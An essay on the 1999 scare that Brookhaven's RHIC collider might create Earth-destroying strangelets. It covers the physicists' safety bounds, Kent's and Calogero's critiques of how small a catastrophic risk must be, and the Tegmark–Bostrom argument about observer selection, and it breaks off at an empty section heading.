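# The RHIC strangelet scare and how to reason about tiny risks of catastrophe

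## The 1999 alarm and the physicists' case for safety

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) is a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York. It drives two beams of gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 3.8-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light and collides them. Physicists built it to make quark-gluon plasma, the hot, dense mix of elementary particles that filled the universe for the first few millionths of a second after the Big Bang. In the summer of 1999, while Brookhaven was still commissioning the machine, newspapers spread the fear that a collision might create a particle able to convert the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. A committee of physicists investigated and found no danger. RHIC began operating in 2000, and no disaster followed.

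Writers on risk still discuss the case because it raised two questions that physics alone could not settle. How small must the chance of destroying the world be before an experiment may go ahead, and how much should we trust a calculation that the chance is that small? Both answers depend on exactly what the physicists argued.

### From a letters page to a committee

In March 1999 *Scientific American* published "A Little Big Bang", in which Madhusree Mukerjee described the physics planned for RHIC. The article alarmed some readers, and *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) quotes two of their letters. Michael Cogill of British Columbia feared that physicists might "somehow alter the underlying nature of things" beyond repair. Walter Wagner asked whether the collider was certain to stay below the energy needed to make a miniature black hole.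 His own calculations put it below that threshold, but he granted that they might be wrong.

The magazine printed the letters in July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Wilczek dismissed the black holes. Then he brought up something neither man had asked about, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would produce small lumps of a new stable form of matter, called strangelets. He added that strangelets, if they exist, would start out very small, and that a doomsday was not plausible. He also mentioned "ice-9", a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. That comparison may have set off the whole alarm, in the view of three theorists who soon wrote their own safety analysis at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory: Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders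 destroy our planet?*

On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran a story by Jonathan Leake headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, Brookhaven then received calls and e-mails from as far away as India and Australia. John Marburger, the laboratory's director, answered the next day that there was "no chance" of a disaster. He had read the letters in *Scientific American*, and by his account in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), an issue of the staff bulletin, he wanted outside physicists to set down the arguments for safety in a single document. He was already organising a committee when the story broke. Robert Jaffe of MIT, who had helped develop the theory of strange matter, chaired it, and the other members were Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale and Wilczek.

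Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), known as the Jaffe review, came out in October 1999, and a revised version followed in 2000. It quickly dismissed two scenarios. The first was that a collision might create a black hole. A black hole forms when a certain measure of gravitational strength reaches 1, and even on deliberately generous assumptions a RHIC collision reaches only 10⁻²². The second was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. The physicists pointed out that cosmic rays, fast nuclei that travel through space, have collided with each other at such energies some 10⁴⁷ times in the region whose effects could have reached us. Strangelets took up most of the revised version, because they thought the wrong kind of strangelet might be dangerous if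 it could exist and RHIC could make it.

### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Protons and neutrons each consist of three quarks, of two light types called up and down. A third type, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the light ones within a fraction of a second. Under great compression, however, light quarks can turn into strange ones. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so tightly packed up and down quarks must fill states of higher and higher energy. At some point the total energy is lower if some of them become strange quarks, which have low-energy states of their own. The result, called strange matter, may exist inside neutron stars. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without the pressure.

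Even if that were so, ordinary nuclei would not turn into strange matter by themselves. Changing one or a few quarks into strange quarks raises the energy of a nucleus. The energy falls only if many quarks change at once, roughly 56 in an iron nucleus.

A strangelet's electric charge determines whether it is dangerous. An up quark has a charge of +⅔, and down and strange quarks have −⅓ each, so equal numbers of the three have no net charge. Since strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them and so be slightly positive. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like the nucleus of an unusually heavy atom, and its charge would repel other nuclei.

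A negative strangelet would attract atomic nuclei. If a collision produced one that lived longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, it would have time to come to rest in the detector or its shielding, where a nearby nucleus would capture it. The strangelet would then absorb several of the nucleus's protons and neutrons, releasing energy. The added protons would make it positive, but if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, it would capture electrons until it was negative again and then attract another nucleus. Larger strangelets have more quarks that can capture electrons, so growth would be exponential, at least until the heat drove the surrounding material away.

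Dar and colleagues traced the later stages. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be too heavy for rock to hold up and would sink to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be bigger than an atom, and the sign of its charge would no longer matter, because gravity and thermal motion could bring matter into it. It would end as a ball of strange matter with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres. If the reaction ran away, the energy released would resemble that of a supernova.

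The strangelet might stop growing early if it reached a size at which a positively charged form was stable, if no stable form existed at the next size up, or if the heat of its own reactions broke it apart. Busza and colleagues chose not to rely on any of these possibilities, because nobody understood quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the forces between quarks, well enough to confirm them.

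### Four conditions, and one number

Instead they listed four things that would all have to be true, with their reasons for doubting each.

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Searches had found none anywhere, and models give a stable form only if one sets a key parameter below its customary value. They called stability unlikely but not impossible.
2. Very small strangelets must also last, since a collision cannot make large ones. But a small lump is mostly surface, and surface costs energy. Below a baryon number (the count of quark triplets, written A) of roughly 10 to 30, theory does not favour them.
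3. A collision must be able to make one. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas the collision is hotter than their binding energy by a factor of ten or so. The authors repeat a comparison with producing an ice cube in a furnace. Earlier experiments at Brookhaven and CERN had looked for strangelets and seen none in up to a billion collisions.
4. The stable form must be negative. Strong enough forces between quarks could favour strange quarks and push the charge below zero, but the same forces tend to pull strange matter apart.

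For the third condition the committee could offer a figure. Experimenters at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older and less energetic Brookhaven accelerator, had measured how often particles emerging from a collision stick together. Each extra baryon multiplies the yield by about 0.02, and each strange quark by an estimated further 0.2. The committee's example of a dangerous strangelet has A = 20 and charge Z = −1. That makes 60 quarks, and with equal numbers of up and down quarks, 22 of them must be strange: 19 × ⅔ − 19 × ⅓ − 22 × ⅓ = −1. (A harmless one with A = 20 and Z = 4 needs only 12.) Nearly every collision yields a deuteron, a nucleus of two baryons, so the count starts there with 18 baryons to add:

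0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ (2.6 × 10⁻³¹) × (4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

Over ten years RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance of making even one such strangelet is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

This estimate is generous within the model, because it assumes that the assembled particles will always rearrange themselves into strange matter. Some of the data also pointed to a strangeness factor nearer 0.03, which would lower the yield per collision to about 10⁻⁶⁴, and the penalties should be more severe at RHIC's higher energy. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that strangelets would form in the same way as the light nuclei the model describes. In another proposed mechanism, "strangeness distillation", the plasma cools by shedding particles that carry off the antimatter partners of strange quarks, leaving a surplus of strange quarks. RHIC might suit that process better than earlier machines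 did. Busza and colleagues thought it very unlikely, since the evidence suggested that the plasma expands too fast to cool by evaporation. They also admitted that strangelet production was hard to model or quantify because it was so improbable.

The fourth condition soon looked even less likely to hold. Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, showed that strange quarks are scarce near the surface of a lump because they are heavy, and this makes the lump's charge more positive. The shift is about 0.3 × A^(−1/3) per baryon, where A is the number of baryons. In one set of calculations, bulk strange matter was negative by at most a millionth of a unit per baryon, and the surface effect outweighed this for every strangelet from A = 100 to A = 10¹⁸. With stronger forces between the quarks, strangelets were still positive up to about A = 10⁷. Two gold nuclei contain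 some 400 baryons, so a small negative strangelet would have to grow through a wide range of sizes at which it would repel the nuclei it needed to absorb. Wong, in *The Safety of Strangelets*, wrote in *Scientific American* that the result should erase any remaining doubts.

That is a slight overstatement. Madsen used a first-order approximation that he called unreliable when the forces are strong, which is when negative strange matter appears. He still judged the general conclusion robust. Theorists then considered a state in which the quarks form pairs. In *Color-flavor locked strangelets*, Madsen found such strangelets markedly more stable than ordinary ones, but still positively charged. *New solutions for the color-flavor locked strangelets* adds slightly negative solutions but reports that positive ones are more stable for the same parameters.

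### What the Moon and the stars can show

All of this is theory about a substance nobody has seen. The cosmic-ray argument was attractive because it seemed to need much less theory: collisions like RHIC's have happened in nature for billions of years, so if they were dangerous, the damage should be visible.

An argument of this kind yields a risk bound, which differs from an estimate. Suppose that N similar collisions have taken place where a disaster would show, and that nobody sees one. If each had a probability p of causing disaster, there should have been about N × p disasters, so p is probably no larger than about 1/N. (At exactly 1/N there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing, so such figures are rough.) How far below 1/N the true value lies, the observation cannot tell. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that the data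 are entirely consistent with a risk of zero. A weak bound may only mean that too few collisions have happened in the right places. The figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵, by contrast, is an estimate: it gives the expected frequency of an event if a particular model holds. (Whether people can treat the survival of their own planet as evidence at all is a further problem, which later writers took up.)

The Moon is the obvious place to look because it has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly, and its soil contains iron. But anything formed in a collision there would move much faster than in a collider. In a collider, two nuclei meet with equal and opposite momentum, so anything that forms at the midpoint is nearly at rest in the laboratory. On the Moon, one nucleus is stationary and the other arrives at almost the speed of light. At RHIC-equivalent energies, what forms at the midpoint would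 move at more than 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, and to survive it would have to stop in lunar rock without a nucleus smashing it on the way. By the formula in the Jaffe review, the A = 20 strangelet's probability of survival is about 17 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light and about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ at half the speed of light.

If strangelets form only near the midpoint, those made at RHIC would survive but those made on the Moon would not, so the Moon's existence would not show that RHIC is safe. Busza and colleagues saw no physical reason for such a pattern. They expected strangelets to emerge mainly among the fragments of the colliding nuclei, some of which would be slow on the Moon. They tried several speed distributions of this sort and cut the lunar count by a factor of a million, slightly more than the worst of them required. The remaining count depended on which natural collisions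 one accepts as substitutes for RHIC's gold-on-gold collisions.

| Collisions taken to resemble RHIC's | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | After the cut for survival | Bound over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

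The last column is RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions divided by the third column. "Gold" stands for all the heaviest nuclei, which are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. The physicists took the first row most seriously because they believed lower energies favour strangelets and iron is a reasonable stand-in for gold. But the bound weakens as the assumptions get closer to the actual experiment, and the bottom row provides no bound because the useful lunar collisions number no more than RHIC's own.

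Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that did not depend on those preferences, so they assumed the worst case, in which strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only near the midpoint. They then looked for natural collisions that resemble those in a collider. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on in interstellar space, and a strangelet produced there would drift slowly through the galaxy. They took a tenth of the speed of light as the highest speed from which a strangelet could be slowed without breaking apart. At that speed, its kinetic energy per baryon is a little less than the binding energy per baryon of a nucleus.

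Let p now be the probability that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Over ten billion years, the head-on encounters would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in every cubic centimetre of the galaxy. The gas that forms a star like the Sun initially fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so each star would inherit an average of 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. In a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, strangelets would then destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year, each in something like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, and the physicists argued that at most half that number could be strangelet explosions without anyone noticing. Therefore p < 10⁻¹⁹, and multiplying by 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of making a slow strangelet in the ten years.

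They also considered stars that convert too slowly to explode. These stars would still give off extra light, and a limit on that light gives about the same bound. Under the most pessimistic assumption about how long a star takes to convert, the bound weakens a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Where the bounds can fail

The CERN paper was meant to be "fool-proof", but it has a gap that the lunar argument lacks. A strangelet might be only metastable and last, say, one second. At RHIC that is enough time for it to stop in the shielding and begin to grow, but in space it would decay millions of years before the surrounding gas became a star. Busza and colleagues acknowledged this in their revised version, after corresponding with the physicist Adrian Kent and with Wagner, whose letter had helped to start the affair. They pointed out that even a ten-millionth of a second was near the upper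 end of their estimates for a strangelet that decays by shedding baryons. A short lifetime also doesn't weaken the lunar argument, because a strangelet on the Moon has as much time to react as one at RHIC. Both arguments therefore fail only if the strangelet is short-lived and the Moon's collisions do not count for some other reason. Busza and colleagues called the speed distribution that would supply such a reason "bizarre", and the short lifetime "less unphysical, but still highly contrived".

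Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, replied that the lunar bounds would fail even without a bizarre distribution if gold makes dangerous strangelets much more readily than iron does. He was deliberately playing devil's advocate and did not argue that the risk was large, but several of his other points also directly affected the numerical bounds. The supernova bound depends on the cube of the speed below which a strangelet survives. If that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the bound would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁵. In space a strangelet meets mostly hydrogen, and its reactions with hydrogen might be harmless even if its reactions with heavier nuclei are not. He also questioned the claim that positively charged strangelets pose no threat at all, since the pressure inside the Sun would overcome their repulsion if some got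 there, perhaps in a reused detector part aboard a spacecraft.

Dar and colleagues conceded a loophole in their argument. If strange matter were stable only in lumps up to slightly less than the Earth's mass, every star could have a strange core without anyone knowing. They calculated that this would require nature's constants to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹, and they accepted "beyond reasonable doubt" as their standard of proof.

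Kent's more general objection is harder to dismiss. Every bound depends partly on assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up. Anyone who asserts a bound of one in fifty million must believe that the chance of those assumptions being wrong is no greater than that, and neither group had tried to say how confident it was in them.

In their revised review, which dropped some of the first version's reassuring descriptions of the margins, Busza and colleagues conceded that worst-case reasoning leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They relied instead on theoretical arguments that negatively charged strange matter is very probably not stable, that small lumps of it are even less likely to be stable, and that a hot collision is among the least likely places for one to form. They knew that QCD could not predict such things in detail, so they trusted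 it only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude. For a disaster to happen at RHIC, several independent arguments with such margins would all have to be wrong.

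## Kent's critique: how small is small enough?

Both groups of physicists claimed in 1999 that the bounds alone showed RHIC to be safe, whatever one thought of the theory, and several commentators repeated the claim. In reply, Kent (2000) argued in *A critical look at catastrophe risk assessments* that the bounds, even if sound, are too high by many orders of magnitude. He published the paper in *Risk Analysis* in 2004 under a slightly different title and posted a corrected version in 2015.

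Two of those commentators, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, wrote in *Nature* that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster". They relied on the bounds instead.

### What the committee took back

The first version of the Jaffe review gave three lunar bounds on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime: 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. It said the two weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them allowed a chance of destroying the Earth as high as about 1 in 10,000.

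They described the CERN paper's bound just as oddly, as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". The bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, and a number 10⁸ times larger is 2. Taken literally, this description would count RHIC as safe at any probability of catastrophe short of certainty. Dar and colleagues made a similar slip in concluding that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so over that time it allows one expected disaster, or a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

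In the second version, of May 2000, a refined calculation made the lunar bounds ten times tighter, but the committee no longer judged them. It wrote that it would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable, or weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. It also shifted its emphasis from empirical evidence to theory. *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC*, in Physics Today, had reported that the scenarios were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence" and put theory second. The revision puts "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" first and the empirical evidence second.

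*Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero 2001) compared the two texts closely. Francesco Calogero was a theoretical physicist in Rome who chaired the council of Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with world security. He noticed that the first version's closing sentence, which claimed that cosmic rays give "ample reassurance", had disappeared, and that the authors now said the bounds were not central to their case. According to Kent, Brookhaven's web pages still directed readers to the first version in September 2000.

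### A mistake in the exponent

In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how four distinguished physicists could have found 1 in 10,000 comfortable. The committee had calculated that if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime. If such events are random and independent, the chance of getting none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. For m = 10,000, that is about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster about as firmly as any observation could.

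But the worry was about a small chance of disaster. If the chance at RHIC is q, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is 10,000 × q, and the Moon survives with probability e^(−10,000q). At q = 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 10 and the Moon would survive only about once in 22,000 times, so its survival is still good evidence against a risk that large. At q = 1 in 10,000, the Moon survives with probability 1/e, or 37 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 it survives about nine times out of ten. The committee may have felt that 10⁻⁴³⁴³ was so small that scaling the danger down could hardly matter. But q multiplies the exponent, so reducing it from 1 to 1 in 10,000 raises the survival probability from 10⁻⁴³⁴³ to 37 per cent.

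This is only a guess at what went wrong, but the remark about "the value required" is consistent with it. Even in the revised review, the stated aim is a probability "far below unity", which is a low standard for a risk to the whole planet.

The same formula shows how far the bounds shift with the standard of proof. Rejecting a risk only when it would have given the Moon less than a 5 per cent chance of survival requires an expected number of 3, which makes the bound three times weaker. In the other direction, Kent argues that the bound can be tightened by at most a factor of e without new assumptions, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 27,000. (He prints 1 in 36,788, apparently by misplacing the digits of 1/e.) Neither adjustment affects his main argument, which is about much larger factors.

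### Expected deaths

Kent's central step is to multiply a catastrophe's probability, p, by the number of people it would kill, N, to get the expected deaths. With N = 6 billion, roughly the world's population in 2000, the CERN paper's main bound gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths. The other bounds work out as follows.

| Bound | Probability over ten years | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
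| Jaffe review: iron on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| CERN paper: stars explode | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| CERN paper: stars convert slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe review: "gold" on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe review: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| The same case in the first version | 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 |

Until its 2015 correction, Kent's paper overstated the weakest of the revised bounds by a factor of two. Expected deaths equal one when p is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Kent holds that a risk must be well below that to be called negligible. Only the figure in the top row is below that value, but he does not think it is far enough below, and it depends on the most favourable assumptions about which collisions count.

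Two premises connect these figures to a decision. One is Kent's claim that if all we know about p is an upper bound, the bound is sufficient reassurance only if we would go ahead knowing that p was equal to it. This test is fair to RHIC even though hardly any physicist thought the true risk was anywhere near the bound. They thought so because of the theory, and the claim under examination was that the bounds would do without it, so anyone who appeals to the theory has given up that claim.

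Kent allows that the theory and the bounds, each fairly reassuring, might be combined into one very reassuring argument. But he warns that they are not independent, because a mistake in the theory of strangelets could also undermine the assumptions used to derive the bounds. Calogero had heard an eminent colleague propose multiplying the probabilities from each argument. He replied with the example of a box holding one black and one white ball. Theory gives a probability of ½ for drawing the black ball, and a long record of past draws also gives ½, but nobody would multiply them and conclude that the probability is ¼.

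The other premise is that many deaths at once are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is then at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent appeals to risk aversion, the ordinary preference for a small, certain loss over a gamble that has the same average loss but could be ruinous. People who buy insurance show this preference with money, but it is less obvious that it carries over to lives. One might say that what matters is the danger to each individual, and as Kent grants, most of us don't worry about a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of death.

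The same reply would justify certain deaths. If RHIC leaked radiation that was sure to kill exactly 120 people, scattered at random over the world, each person's risk would again be 2 × 10⁻⁸, yet surely nobody would let the machine run. Anyone who accepts the gamble but refuses the leak has to think that certain deaths are worse than the same expected number of deaths from a gamble that will very probably kill nobody. Some people do think that. But the view is harder to defend because the gamble also risks every other species, the whole record of human culture and all later generations, none of which the figure of 120 includes.

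### A limit borrowed from radiation policy

Keeping expected deaths below one is a minimal requirement, so Kent looked at what regulators require in practice. He used the rules of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board for disposing of solid nuclear waste. The board required operators to keep the risk of serious harm to health below 10⁻⁵ a year and to continue reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. It set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for unlikely natural events that could cause the waste to seriously harm people. These figures apply to the people most exposed, usually a few to a few hundred, and the events would typically kill fewer than ten people.

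Kent reads this as a policy that a risk of killing about five people must not exceed 10⁻⁶ a year. Killing everyone would mean six billion deaths, about a billion times as many. If the permitted probability falls in proportion, the limit for killing everyone is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The CERN paper's main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times this limit, and the weakest of the revised lunar bounds is a billion times the limit. Kent considers the threshold lenient because the calculation gives no weight to future generations and counts a disaster a billion times larger as only a billion times worse.

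A defender of RHIC could dispute the reading. The board's figures limit the risk to an individual in the exposed group, and by that measure RHIC would pass easily, since a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of everyone dying gives each person a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of dying. Strictly, then, the policy does not imply 10⁻¹⁵. It takes the premise about many deaths to get there. But the board wrote its rules for accidents that kill a handful of people, and it would be strange to apply them unchanged to one that kills everybody. Some tightening must follow, and the argument is over how much. (Starting from the board's 10⁻⁵ instead of its 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻¹⁴, which would not have helped RHIC.)

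Counting future people lowers the limit much further. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years with a steady population of 10¹⁰, each living 100 years, the number of lives still to come is 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷, about ten million times the number alive today. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million gives a limit of 10⁻²² a year. Kent leaves out settlement of other planets, which would lower the limit again. But he also doesn't allow for the chance that humanity dies out early for some other reason. If humanity had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting the full billion years, the limit would be nearer 10⁻¹⁹.

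Kent defends the equal weighting of future lives partly by pointing out that the radiation board itself promised future people at least as much protection as present ones. This gives him only limited support, because the board was protecting people who will exist, whereas the destruction of the Earth would prevent people from existing, and Kent admits that it is hard to say who that would harm. He also suggests testing one's view by asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must put great weight on the future. Kent accepts that anyone who answers no will find the argument for 10⁻²² unconvincing, and he does not claim to know which answer most people would give.

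### Benefits, progress and asteroids

One objection to these thresholds is that they consider only harms, when a risk is worth taking only for some benefit. Kent thinks this is partly fair. It does not affect the comparison with 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to run RHIC at the expense of 120 lives already know about its scientific benefits. The objection has more force against the 10⁻¹⁵ threshold. RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves an enormous number of lives, and Kent concedes that the chance of this, though perhaps small, need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. One can equally imagine unforeseen harms. Kent does not dwell on this concession, but it is a large one, because at probabilities this low, speculative benefits can outweigh the danger, so the threshold cannot settle the decision alone. He does insist that anyone who argues from benefits is admitting that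 the risk may not be negligible and claiming that it is worth running, and the physicists had not made that case.

Kent also addressed the objection that such limits would bring collider physics, and much else, to a halt. He answered that nobody had yet produced a specific activity that the limits would stop for no good reason. For RHIC, he thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps a series of cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal. He was prepared to accept that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. The preprint also mentioned that commercial magnetic storage achieves error rates below 10⁻¹⁵. The later version leaves this out. That was wise, because engineers can measure a disk's error rate by reading it repeatedly, but nobody can measure the risk of destroying the Earth through repeated trials.

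Calogero shared some of the worry about excessive caution. He pointed out that every act, even taking a breath, has some nonzero probability of ending the world, so a limit of zero would forbid everything. He proposed setting the limit by comparison with natural risks. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, which would probably end human life, hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. He thought a man-made risk should be ten to ten thousand times smaller than that, and he would approve a worthwhile project whose risk was reliably below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

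He meant this for major undertakings, which are few. If each of six billion people ran a separate one-in-a-trillion risk every year, the total would be 0.6 per cent a year, and humanity would probably not last many more centuries. We therefore can't tell whether a limit on each activity is strict enough unless we know how many activities will use it.

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed looser versions of the same idea, which Kent calls the "asteroid test". The natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact, allowing for the chance that some people would survive, is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year, and the test accepts any artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹. Kent found that many thoughtful people thought this reasonable and many others thought it irrational, and he agreed with the second group. Everyone alive today will almost certainly die within 120 years, yet an industry that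 killed another 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that the deaths were few compared with natural ones. People also have not simply accepted the asteroid risk, since scientists are seriously considering ways to detect and deflect asteroids.

Most of the bounds fail the test anyway. The CERN paper's main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, fails narrowly, and the weakest revised lunar bound, 10⁻⁶ a year, fails by a factor of a thousand. The strongest lunar bound, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, passes but is still twice Calogero's limit.

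Another objection is that people happily take up dangerous pleasures, so perhaps a species should not organise itself around staying alive either. Kent grants that this is arguable, but replies that policy is based on counting lives because more people agree that lives are important than agree on the importance of anything else, and that nobody had proposed another measure with comparable support.

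### The physicists' replies and a different procedure

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three theorists behind the CERN paper, dismissed the multiplication by world population as "absurd". But Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths is the most that the CERN bound allows, not a forecast. It would be absurd as a forecast, because if the theory is right, dangerous strangelets do not exist and the expected number of deaths is zero. Kent accepts that the risk may be exactly zero, and he deliberately leaves open whether the theoretical arguments are convincing enough on their own. De Rújula and his colleagues had set theory aside and offered the bound as proof of safety.

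Marburger, Brookhaven's director, replied that no risk assessment of this kind was possible. He had a point, because "probability" covers two different things, as Calogero explains. Whether dangerous strangelets can exist is a fact about nature, and a probability for it only measures our ignorance. If they can exist, how often a collision would make one is a matter of chance, like the throw of a die. We can't get the first kind of probability from a record of past cases. But if that makes an assessment impossible, there are also no grounds for treating the bounds as reassuring, as Marburger had done in October 1999. His reply is also hard to reconcile with the "no chance" of disaster that Physics World had quoted from him that July.

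Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts who found no danger, but he wanted them to try harder to quantify their confidence. He said he would be puzzled if the money spent on studying the risk came to less than a few per cent of the cost of the machine.

Kent proposes that people agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that researchers find out well in advance whether the experiment can meet them. At Brookhaven the committee reported only after the laboratory had built the machine, and it had no agreed standard by which to judge its figures. Kent also wants experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. This is hard to arrange because, as Calogero observed, the people who know most about such collisions are often the ones most eager to see the results. Calogero suggested using two teams, a practice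 that he understood to be common with nuclear power stations. A "blue team", usually organised by those who plan the plant, assesses the danger as objectively as it can, while a "red team", organised by those who must authorise it, does its best to prove that the plant is unsafe.

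## 2005 to 2010: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Every cosmic-ray argument starts from something that has survived. In *Nature* in 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether survival is good evidence of safety when the survivor is one's own planet. A longer version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005), argued that it is not. Suppose that vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, sterilised a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. Hardly any planets would last, but any observers would live on one that had, and would see a long history without disaster. Because of this bias, called an observation selection effect, nearly four billion years of life on Earth cannot rule out such a high rate of vacuum decay.

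Observer selection weakens some of the arguments about RHIC more than others. The CERN paper's supernova bound is less affected because it counts explosions in other stars, which astronomers can watch from a safe distance. The Moon's survival is more doubtful evidence. If the Moon had turned into strange matter in a violent reaction, it would probably have sterilised the Earth as well, and nobody would be here to notice. The problem is worst for vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so we could not see it happen anywhere else before it reached us.

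### A repair and its faults

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth having survived. Such evidence is easy to find for black holes and strangelets. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed, and people could have survived to see it if one had. This argument fails if a collapsing planet throws out particles that destroy its neighbours. In a revised version of their paper that December, they also used the survival of very old stars.

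Observations of other planets and stars can't limit the rate of vacuum decay, so they used the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, almost all civilisations would have arisen early, before disaster could reach them. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t, multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes, and calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as ours. That chance was less than one in a thousand if τ was below 1.1 billion years, so they put the natural rate of catastrophe at no more than about 10⁻⁹ a year. They also took from the Jaffe review that nature would set off such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Dividing by a thousand gave a bound of 10⁻¹²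 a year for accelerators, which they called "reassuringly small".

Kent replied within weeks, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He objected to the factor e^(−t/τ). A planet only has to survive from its formation until observers evolve on it. If the danger is constant, planets that formed early and planets that formed late have the same chance of lasting that long, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the danger. The factor is justified only if the danger had been acting on the Earth's future location since the Big Bang. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, and a strangelet that arrived too early would probably not still be there when the Earth formed.

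Vacuum decay is different because it would prevent planets from forming as effectively as it would destroy them. In the revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom used the formation date only for vacuum decay, and thanked Kent for spotting the loopholes. The selection effect still holds after his reply, as does the evidence from other planets and old stars.

The extrapolation to accelerators fails under sufficiently conservative assumptions. Kent, who credited the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga with stressing this, pointed out that the Jaffe review then shows only that the risk from an accelerator is less than a tenth of the natural risk, not less than a thousandth. Even if the natural rate is right, that gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Physicists thought those assumptions unlikely, but to claim a limit of 10⁻¹², one must show that the chance of their being true is small compared with 10⁻¹²,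 and nobody had.

### A formula for flawed arguments

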